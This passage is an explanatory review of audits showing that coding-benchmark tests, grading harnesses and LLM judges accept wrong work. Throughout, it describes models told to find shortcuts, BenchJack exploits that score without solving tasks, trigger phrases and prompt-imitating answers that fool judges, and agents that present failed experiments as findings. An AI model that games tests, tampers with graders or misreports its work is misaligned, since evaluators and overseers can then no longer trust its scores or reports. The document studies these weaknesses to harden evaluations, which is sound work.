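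Work that behaves differently from the reference solution isn't always wrong. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The sample is also small, with 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Even if those tasks were typical, the 95% interval around 22.4% would run from about 13% to 36%.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They told three models to find shortcuts on 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks, without letting them read the checker. The models passed 4,848 times, and an LLM judge classified 75% of these passes as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total, including 13 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task required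 a virtual display with three resolutions, and a model replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. The count depends on the judge, but a manual check of the first 49 tasks with a hack found no errors.

Attackers that can read the checker may find holes that others miss. In a task that rewarded fast code for graphics processors, the checker timed each attacker's code against a reference program. Attackers that could read the checker twice thought of slowing down the reference program, while those that couldn't read it never thought of this in 49 attempts.

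Rajan also attacked benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 got one try per task without the tests and one with them, except on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it got up to two with them. Rajan counted a pass only if the patch then failed an extra test that the reference solution passes.

| Benchmark | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 (a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro) | 23 of 100 |
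| DeepSWE (original tasks with hand-written tests) | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 1 of 67 |

The 23% is discouraging, because engineers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks before that edition came out. The science tasks held up best. A more persistent attacker, given an hour per task, passed none of the 61 it finished. But when Rajan corrupted correct scientific results in simple ways, such as by scaling them, 5 of 40 graders accepted a clearly wrong result. An attacker may never try such corruptions, because it looks for an easy way to pass.

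A checker that runs the whole system instead of a few tests can still accept wrong work. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) grades fixes to robot navigation software by driving a simulated robot with the patched code. Tuzikov wrote 11 counterfeit patches that hid a failure without repairing it, and the checker accepted them all. A statistical comparison of recordings from the same runs rejected 4 of the counterfeits and none of five correct fixes. With a looser threshold, it rejected 7 counterfeits but also one correct fix. One counterfeit accepted a new setting and reported success, but stored the value where nothing would read it, and the robot moved no differently. If a counterfeit and a correct fix produce the same recordings, no rule for judging those recordings can separate them, so the checker has to record more about the software's state.

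### Wrong fixes that nobody planted

Attacks show what wrong work the tests can accept, but how much gets through also depends on what agents submit when nobody asks them to cheat. One source of evidence is the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. It consists of 5,016 recorded agent runs, which the developers kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan selected runs whose patches differed in wording from the reference solution, one per task, and compared the behaviour of 873 of these patches with that of the reference solutions.

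Of the 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the bug report describes. A reviewing model read those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of all patches). It judged 91 to be harmless, for instance because only the order or formatting of the output had changed, and could not decide on 18. One of the wrong fixes checked for the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed a login service's check for an encrypted connection.

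A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and flagged 32 more, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Both reviewers were Claude models, and no person labelled any of the cases. The 12 software projects were not a random sample of the 123 in the dataset. In two other public training sets, Rajan found rates of 5.4% (of 485 patches in R2E-Gym) and 2.3% (of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces). Rajan didn't test whether a few percent of wrong examples harms a model, and it may not do much harm. But the examples that passed the filter include the lookup table for random seeds, which is a working example of special-casing.

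If weak tests inflate published scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. Across 134 public SWE-bench submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run than on other tasks that people rated as equally difficult. It was higher on the hacked tasks for 130 of the 134 submissions.

Most of this gap arises because some tasks are easier to pass than others, whether honestly or not. Sonnet 5.5 got a patch of any kind past the tests on only 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. Comparing those 32 with the remaining tasks gives almost the same gap, 27.1 points. When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs, tasks hackable in at least two of them still had higher pass rates than equally passable tasks chosen at random (*p* = 0.014). This comparison is fragile because 35 of the 39 passable tasks were hackable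 in at least one run. Having 134 submissions also adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all faced the same 49 tasks.

### Stricter tests for work that had passed

An auditor can also write better tests and run them on patches that real systems have submitted, instead of writing wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write such tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the old tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the reference solution that still passed, and added tests to reject them.

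At the end of 2025, the top 30 systems on the leaderboard had a total of 11,041 passing patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. Of these, 47 had incorrect logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

Tests modelled on a reference solution can require incidental details of that solution. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks, found this problem in 53 tasks, and corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks would lower the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. In one of their examples, a Django task, they count 25 patches as wrong, which is debatable. The task asked for a new way of passing a database password to another program. The reference solution first converts the password to text, and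 the 25 patches don't. That matters only if someone has set a password that isn't text, and Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, argue that people writing tests in advance can't anticipate how a particular submission will fail, so their system examines each passing submission separately. An agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for code that the official tests never run, and searches for signs of special-casing or tampering. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass on the reference solution and fail on the submission. A second agent then decides whether the task description asks for the tested behaviour, without using the reference solution to infer requirements.

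The attempts came from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share rejected | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
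| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 rejected attempts. Its developers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from software projects. In one task, the official tests compared a compressed file's size with that of another file. A submission passed this check by cutting its file to one byte shorter than the other, which made it impossible to decompress.

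Rajan also checked DeepSWE and judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) wrong, compared with 43.5% in Yao and colleagues' audit. Rajan's patches came from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available. The two audits used different models and attempts, but this can hardly explain a nearly fiftyfold difference.

In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, gave a different result from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the task. Two reviewing models both classified 47 of these as wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of the 47, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The two audits may therefore have found discrepancies about equally often but differed in how readily a discrepancy counted as an error. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two audits' figures, and narrowing it down would require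 people to read a sample of the disputed patches.

### Tests that reject correct work

The audits so far looked for false positives, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports one that mostly found false negatives, where tests reject correct work. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

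In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a detail that the task description left open. One test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so it crashed on correct fixes that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something outside the described task. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

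OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks could contain more. The audit is also a poor guide to how often the tests accept wrong work, because o3 would rarely fail a task whose tests accept almost anything.

Overly strict tests favor models that have already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that was never clearly specified in the task, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce at least one reference solution or its details from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

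OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. According to its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers identified 249 (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit of the whole benchmark and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

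This time OpenAI's reviewers looked both for tests that accept wrong work and for problems that make correct work fail. The agents judged that the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks was tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The other main problems were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, which mostly cause correct work to fail.

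The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests and good guesses could explain some of those passes. For the rest, the models probably remembered the published fix or, as in Jain's experiments, found it while working.

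### Why the percentages can't be compared

The audits count different things, and the attempts they examine come from different places.

| Audit | What it counts | Who made the attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, attack on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks whose tests accept a deviating patch | A model told to cheat | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 |
| Zhong, Segal and colleagues | Tasks whose checker accepts a hack | Three models told to cheat | 16% of 1,968 |
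| Rajan, training data | Accepted patches judged wrong | Agents doing the task | 6.9% of 873 |
| Yu and colleagues | Accepted patches that fail new tests | Leaderboard systems | 19.8% of 11,041 |
| Yao and colleagues | Accepted attempts that break a requirement | Models doing the task | 34.4% of 4,487 |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks with serious flaws, mostly unfair tests | None; engineers reviewed often-failed tasks | 59.4% of 138 |
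| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Broken tasks of any kind | None; agents and engineers reviewed flagged tasks | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 |

The percentage of tasks affected is usually much higher than the percentage of patches that are wrong, because a task counts as affected if even one of its patches is wrong. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, and 50.2% of the tasks had at least one rejected patch.

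The share of passing attempts that gets rejected on review depends heavily on the review method, even when the attempts are the same. Yao and colleagues applied three methods to the 2,931 passing attempts from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. Tests written in advance by the SWE-ABS procedure rejected 8.5%, and their own full audit rejected 43%. A reduced version of their audit, which examines a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others, rejected 63.6%. About half of the attempts rejected by the reduced version had passed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which can make a test fair for one submission but questionable for another.

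Averaging such numbers would therefore be meaningless. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 39 studies and other sources on whether accepted patches are correct, and for this reason declined to estimate an overall rate. They recommend that every audit state where its tests came from, who or what decided the expected results, and how many cases remained uncertain. They also warn against treating the reference solution as the only right answer. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developers' own.

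### Faults in the harness

Good tests don't help if a submission can interfere with the software that runs them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults behind past incidents of reward hacking into eight classes. It also presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for these faults in a benchmark's code and write an exploit, a program that scores as highly as possible without attempting the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

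BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks. The last column lists those on which each class of fault made the main exploit possible.

| Class of fault | What goes wrong | Main exploit on |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader uses | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the expected answers in its files or online | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
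| Running submitted code | The grader executes text that the agent wrote | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Instructions to the judge | An LLM judge can mistake part of the answer for its own instructions | None |
| Loose text matching | An answer passes if the expected words appear anywhere in it | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring code skips a check or doesn't treat an error as a failure | MLE-Bench |
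| Trusting reported results | The grader accepts test results or scores that the agent could have altered | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it doesn't need, which make other faults worse | None |

The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection, where the exploit fully defeated only one part. Wang and colleagues counted 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. The benchmark-wide flaws produced the near-perfect scores. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs the submitted code in the same environment as the tests and accepts whatever results are reported. A submission that can alter those results passes nearly all 500 tasks, however carefully the tests were written.

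These scores also depend on the attacker. BenchJack broke nearly all of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, helped by reading the benchmark's code first to find weaknesses. The three models that could not read the checker hacked only 13 of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reported an earlier Berkeley audit in which an exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld, a test of using desktop software. BenchJack later scored above 90% there, most likely because its attacks were better.

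Harnesses can be made much harder to attack. When Rajan asked an attacker specifically for harness attacks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, only one worked, which turned off part of the checking in a mathematical proof. All attempts to alter the test software or the recorded score failed.

### Exploitable is not the same as exploited

BenchJack got near-perfect scores using exploits it wrote itself, but those scores don't show that any system on a leaderboard used the same exploits. If a model completed the tasks on a badly isolated benchmark without exploiting it, its score is still valid. Outsiders can't tell from the score alone whether a model used an exploit, so a harness flaw makes a result uncertain without showing that it is too high.

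Evidence that someone actually exploited a benchmark has to come from the runs themselves. IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues say it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' stored history. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had done the same on that benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

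Wrong passes can also be common without any exploitation. Most of the 100 rejected patches that Yu and colleagues sorted by hand look like ordinary, honest mistakes that the tests failed to catch.

Whether published scores should be corrected up or down is less clear than these audits suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, Yao and colleagues lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 80.5% to 74.4% by removing wrong passes, but they didn't add back correct patches that the tests had rejected. If more than 31% of the failed attempts were correct, the original score was too low. OpenAI's audit makes that conceivable, although a flawed test doesn't prove that the patches it rejected were right. Wrong passes and wrong rejections are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit as showing that tests could pass incorrect solutions, when it found that they reject correct ones.

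Weak tests make rankings even less reliable than scores. Before Yu and colleagues added their tests, 2.4 percentage points separated the top five systems on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests lowered those five scores by 12.0 to 16.6 points, so the drops varied by almost twice the original gap between first and fifth. The second-place system moved up to first, and the third-place system fell to eighth. A lead of one or two points on such a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one system fixes more bugs than another.

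## How are LLM judges led to approve bad answers?

Leaderboards for chat, advice and essays have no tests to make stricter, so they rely on LLM judges. Bad answers win approval from these judges through the text the judges read.

### What a judge receives

Suppose the policy is asked how many days 2023 and 2024 have together, and it answers "365 + 365 = 730". The right answer is 731, because 2024 is a leap year. The harness pastes the response, the question and anything else the judge should consider into a fixed prompt template that describes the judge's task.

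*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an arrangement that is common in training. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the question asks for the total number of days in two years, one of them 2024, and the policy answers 730. With the reference answer of 731, the judge only has to compare the two numbers. Without it, the judge must determine that 2024 is a leap year, and if it makes the same mistake as the policy, it accepts 730. A rubric replaces the single verdict with several smaller ones, such as whether the response gives the length of each year.

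Chat benchmarks mostly don't use reference answers. In MT-Bench, the judge scores one response at a time from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge compares a response from the tested model with one from a fixed baseline model and picks the better one. The tested model's result is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

In all these formats, the judge's input is one string of text. Only wording and layout separate the developer's instructions from the answer under review. The judge has no access to anything outside that string. If a response describes an experiment, the judge can check whether the description makes sense, but unless the harness supplies the logs, it has to infer whether anyone ran it.

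### Errors that nobody provoked

LLM judges accept many wrong answers even when nobody is trying to fool them. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% for an LLM verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%. The index *J*, which multiplies the training signal when errors are random, is therefore 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the LLM.

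Rubric judges also tend to err by accepting bad answers rather than rejecting good ones. The weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested on medical answers showed this tendency more strongly on science questions, with 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives. But Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics that erred in the other direction, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

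An LLM judge without a reference answer can miss more errors as the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers such a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. The same judge rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A judge's error rate on an earlier policy may therefore be a poor estimate of its error rate on the current one.

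### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao and colleagues found a stranger weakness when a training run collapsed. The policy wrote only phrases that normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept approving them. To see how common this was, they tested ten near-empty responses, some of them just a punctuation mark or a blank space and the rest stock openers such as "Solution" in several languages. They gave judges all ten as answers to questions from five datasets, along with the reference answers, and any approval was a false positive.

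The table compares these results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human labels. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
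| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judge ordinary answers almost equally accurately, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often. A developer who compared only their accuracy would not have seen this difference. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted near-empty answers at a low average rate, but it still accepted one of the ten responses on 87% of the questions in one dataset.

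Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the near-empty answers to general-knowledge questions but 28.2% of those to AIME, a set of hard competition problems. o1 accepted the fewest on AIME, at 0.4%, and the most on grade-school arithmetic, at 17.6%.

An LLM judge can approve a response that is only a colon, even when its prompt includes the reference answer. Perhaps a capable judge works out the solution from the question, finds that it matches the reference answer, and approves, although the response contributed nothing. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positives on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. This would also explain why Qwen2.5-72B did worse on arithmetic than on AIME, where it is less likely to find the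 solution. But Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more bad responses on AIME, so the explanation must be incomplete.

Removing the question isn't a general remedy either. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, and many answers outside mathematics make no sense without the question.

Using a bigger judge doesn't reliably reduce false positives. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest rarely accepted near-empty answers, but it agreed with people hardly more often than chance. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

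Blocking the ten responses isn't enough either. Zhao and colleagues used automatic search to find a phrase similar in meaning to one of them, and GPT-4o accepted it on 16.1% of the arithmetic questions. Further training does remove most of the weakness to the original ten. The commercial judges in the table are well behind today's best models, so the rates for current judges may differ.

### Triggers from the judge's own vocabulary

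Earlier attacks on language models often used strings of gibberish, which a policy would practically never write during training. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) looked for triggers that a policy could plausibly produce. It searched among short phrases that the judge, itself a language model, rates as likely to appear where an answer belongs. The judges reply "yes" or "no", depending on which word has the higher internal score. A phrase counts as a trigger if it makes "yes" score higher than "no" for a wrong answer.

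They tested six open models on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the phrases they found produced false positives on more than 90% of the questions. The ten responses from Zhao and colleagues had average false positive rates between 54% and 72% on three of the datasets and 96.5% on the fourth.

The 90% figure is an upper bound for two reasons. First, the judge was counted as fooled on a question if any phrase in the pool worked, and one pool contained 936 phrases. A typical single phrase worked on about 30% of the questions. Second, the phrase replaced the whole answer, whereas a policy would more often write a wrong solution containing the phrase.

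When Li and colleagues added the phrases to the end of wrong solutions, the acceptance rates were much lower. Omni-Judge, a specialised judge for mathematics, accepted 58.1%, and a small Llama model accepted 27.5%. The Qwen and Gemma models accepted at most 23%, and two specialised judges accepted none. Even 23% is high for a reward, because training will search for its weaknesses, but it is well below the near-total failure that the headline result suggests.

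Cleaning the answers before judging helps with only some judges. Removing phrases that contain unusual symbols, formatting markers or words that belong in a verdict lowered Omni-Judge's false-positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also triggered false positives. One everyday word, submitted as the entire answer, was approved for 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

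A judge that rarely accepts one pool of phrases can still be vulnerable to other attacks. General-Verifier's acceptance rate stayed below 4% on every dataset in this test but reached 32% under a different kind of attack, which imitated the formatting of a conversation. Judges are also sometimes right to accept an apparent trigger. A search aimed directly at Omni-Judge produced 526 phrases that it accepted, but 491 contained the right answer, and the other 35 each worked on only one question.

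The output format may also matter. Huang and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, found that simple patterns succeeded in up to 77.9% of cases against verifiers that write out a verdict, while verifiers that directly output a score stayed robust. But using a score isn't enough protection by itself. Li and colleagues found that phrases discovered on a small yes-or-no judge also worked on a much larger model that gives scores from 1 to 5. The larger model gave 4 or more to 80.9% of bad answers that contained the phrases, compared with 37.7% without them.

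### A constant answer that beat the best chatbots

A policy can also exploit the fact that the judge receives its instructions and the answer in one string. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text, to three chat benchmarks that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. They assumed a cheat would not know the test questions, so they prepared the text using a different public set of questions.

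The first responses written to fool the judge contained only self-praise or a request for a high rating. They won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, so such appeals rarely worked on the judge even in 2024.

The successful answer imitated the structure of the judge's prompt. The judge misidentified where the real answer began and ended, and apparently compared passages that the null model had supplied. A handwritten answer of this kind had a win rate of 76.8%, and an automatic search for a better opening raised it to 86.5%.

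| Benchmark | Best verified real model, October 2024 | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 8.96 | 9.55 |

A person reading the null model's answers would have given it no wins, so a high win rate on those benchmarks was no evidence of ability. But Zheng and colleagues attacked only one judge, from 2024, through templates they could read, which a developer can change. Their result doesn't establish how today's judges would respond to the same text.

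*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists JudgeDeceiver as the first attack to find instructions for a judge by automatic optimisation. It also describes much smaller manipulations, such as adding emojis to text that a judge screens for harmful content. Cheerful emojis push the verdict towards "harmless" and negative ones towards "harmful". An emoji affects the verdict both by breaking the text into unfamiliar pieces and through its meaning.

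Instructions aimed at the judge require a person who wants to cheat or a policy that has learned to cheat. They matter less when an easier exploit is available, and none of BenchJack's main exploits needed them.

### Accounts of work that nobody did

Flattery failed against GPT-4, but a plausible report is harder to dismiss, and current agents write such reports about research they have done badly. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

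The people who graded this could look at the setup, but a judge with only the written report would have seen a clear numerical result and might have had no reason to suspect that it came from a mistake. The result would get credit on a rubric item for stating key findings.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent research paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

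Neither test used an LLM judge to grade these reports, so they don't measure a judge's error rate. They show that misleading reports occur in ordinary work, even when nobody is trying to cheat. The fix is to give the judge the measurements or logs, as in the flight-booking example, where the agent's final message could disagree with the database.

### Length, position and style

Judges favour long answers and certain styles even when comparing genuine answers. Researchers knew this before the null-model experiment, and AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusted its win rates to cancel the advantage of length. Because the null model's answer was short, the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

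When comparing two answers, GPT-4 often preferred whichever came first, and Zheng and colleagues exploited this preference in the text they wrote for their null model. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the preference, but they wrote the text to win in either position.

Judges can also reward style instead of sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a process reward model, a grader that scores each step of a solution instead of the final answer. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing should have made little difference if the grader had been scoring only the logic.

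### Preference for the judge's own writing

Developers often use models from the same family to write answers and to judge them, so a judge that favours its own writing is a practical problem. An early paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models rate news summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the scores they gave their own summaries with the scores they gave summaries from other sources. For example, if GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary of an article 2.0 and its own summary 3.0, Claude 2's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean equal treatment. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries.

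A score of 0.4 doesn't prove bias, because GPT-4's summary may have been better. Researchers later tried to rule this out. According to Cognitive Bleed's *AI Research Briefs*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones 87% to 88% of the time, and AI-written scientific abstracts 77% of the time. Dataconomy describes what seems to be the same experiment, and reports that people who compared the same texts without knowing who wrote them sometimes slightly preferred the AI-written ones. The quality people perceived therefore doesn't seem to explain why GPT-4's preference was so strong.

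This bias could affect who gets hired. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises an experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than other equally qualified applicants.

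Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own answers and could strengthen it.

### Why adding judges helps so little

Taking a vote among several judges helps only if they make different errors. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. A majority vote accepts only 2.8% of wrong answers if the judges' errors are independent, but 10%, the same as a single judge, if they all make the same errors.

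*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Averaged over all pairs of judges, the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors.

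A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·φ).

Nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8·0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would provide only 2.5. The first five of the nine judges already provided 1.96.

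The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, but were still wrong on 9.1% of them. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

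Some of the panel's shortfall could come from the items instead of the judges. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, and the nine models may share a reading that a large minority of people also hold. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. The effective number of votes was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers.

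A panel still has some value. The nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so their vote was 4.5 points better than picking one at random. Picking the best judge requires labelled examples, and the best on one dataset wasn't the best on another.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when given the correct answers. Kohli cites CARE, a method that models the influences that judges share, which reduced errors by up to 25% in its developers' tests. Gupta and Joshi add that CARE neutralised two of the near-empty responses, and they consider the disagreement between these results unresolved.

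A vote offers even less protection when the same trigger works on most of the panel. Qwen2.5-72B accepted one of Zhao and colleagues' openers on 90.9% of the arithmetic questions, Llama-3-70B on 86.5% and Llama-3-8B on 88.3%. The three rejection rates add up to 34.3%, and the panel rejects the opener only when at least two judges do, so it can reject it on at most half that, or about 17% of the questions. A majority of the three would therefore accept the opener at least 82% of the time, however their errors overlap.

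### When a judge is still the better grader

Good LLM judges agree closely with people on ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues compared their verdicts with people's on 500 answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.90, and even Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted most near-empty answers, reached 0.88. A judge can agree closely with people and still have a serious weakness to triggers because ordinary answers hardly ever contain them.

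Rule checkers reject many correct answers, especially outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. They also cite an audit by Xu and colleagues, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The rules that did so well on MATH-500 would be a poor choice for VerifyBench, which includes expressions and short texts as well as numbers. On that benchmark, a widely used rule checker was right 67.0% of the time, compared with more than 92% for the large general-purpose judges in the table.

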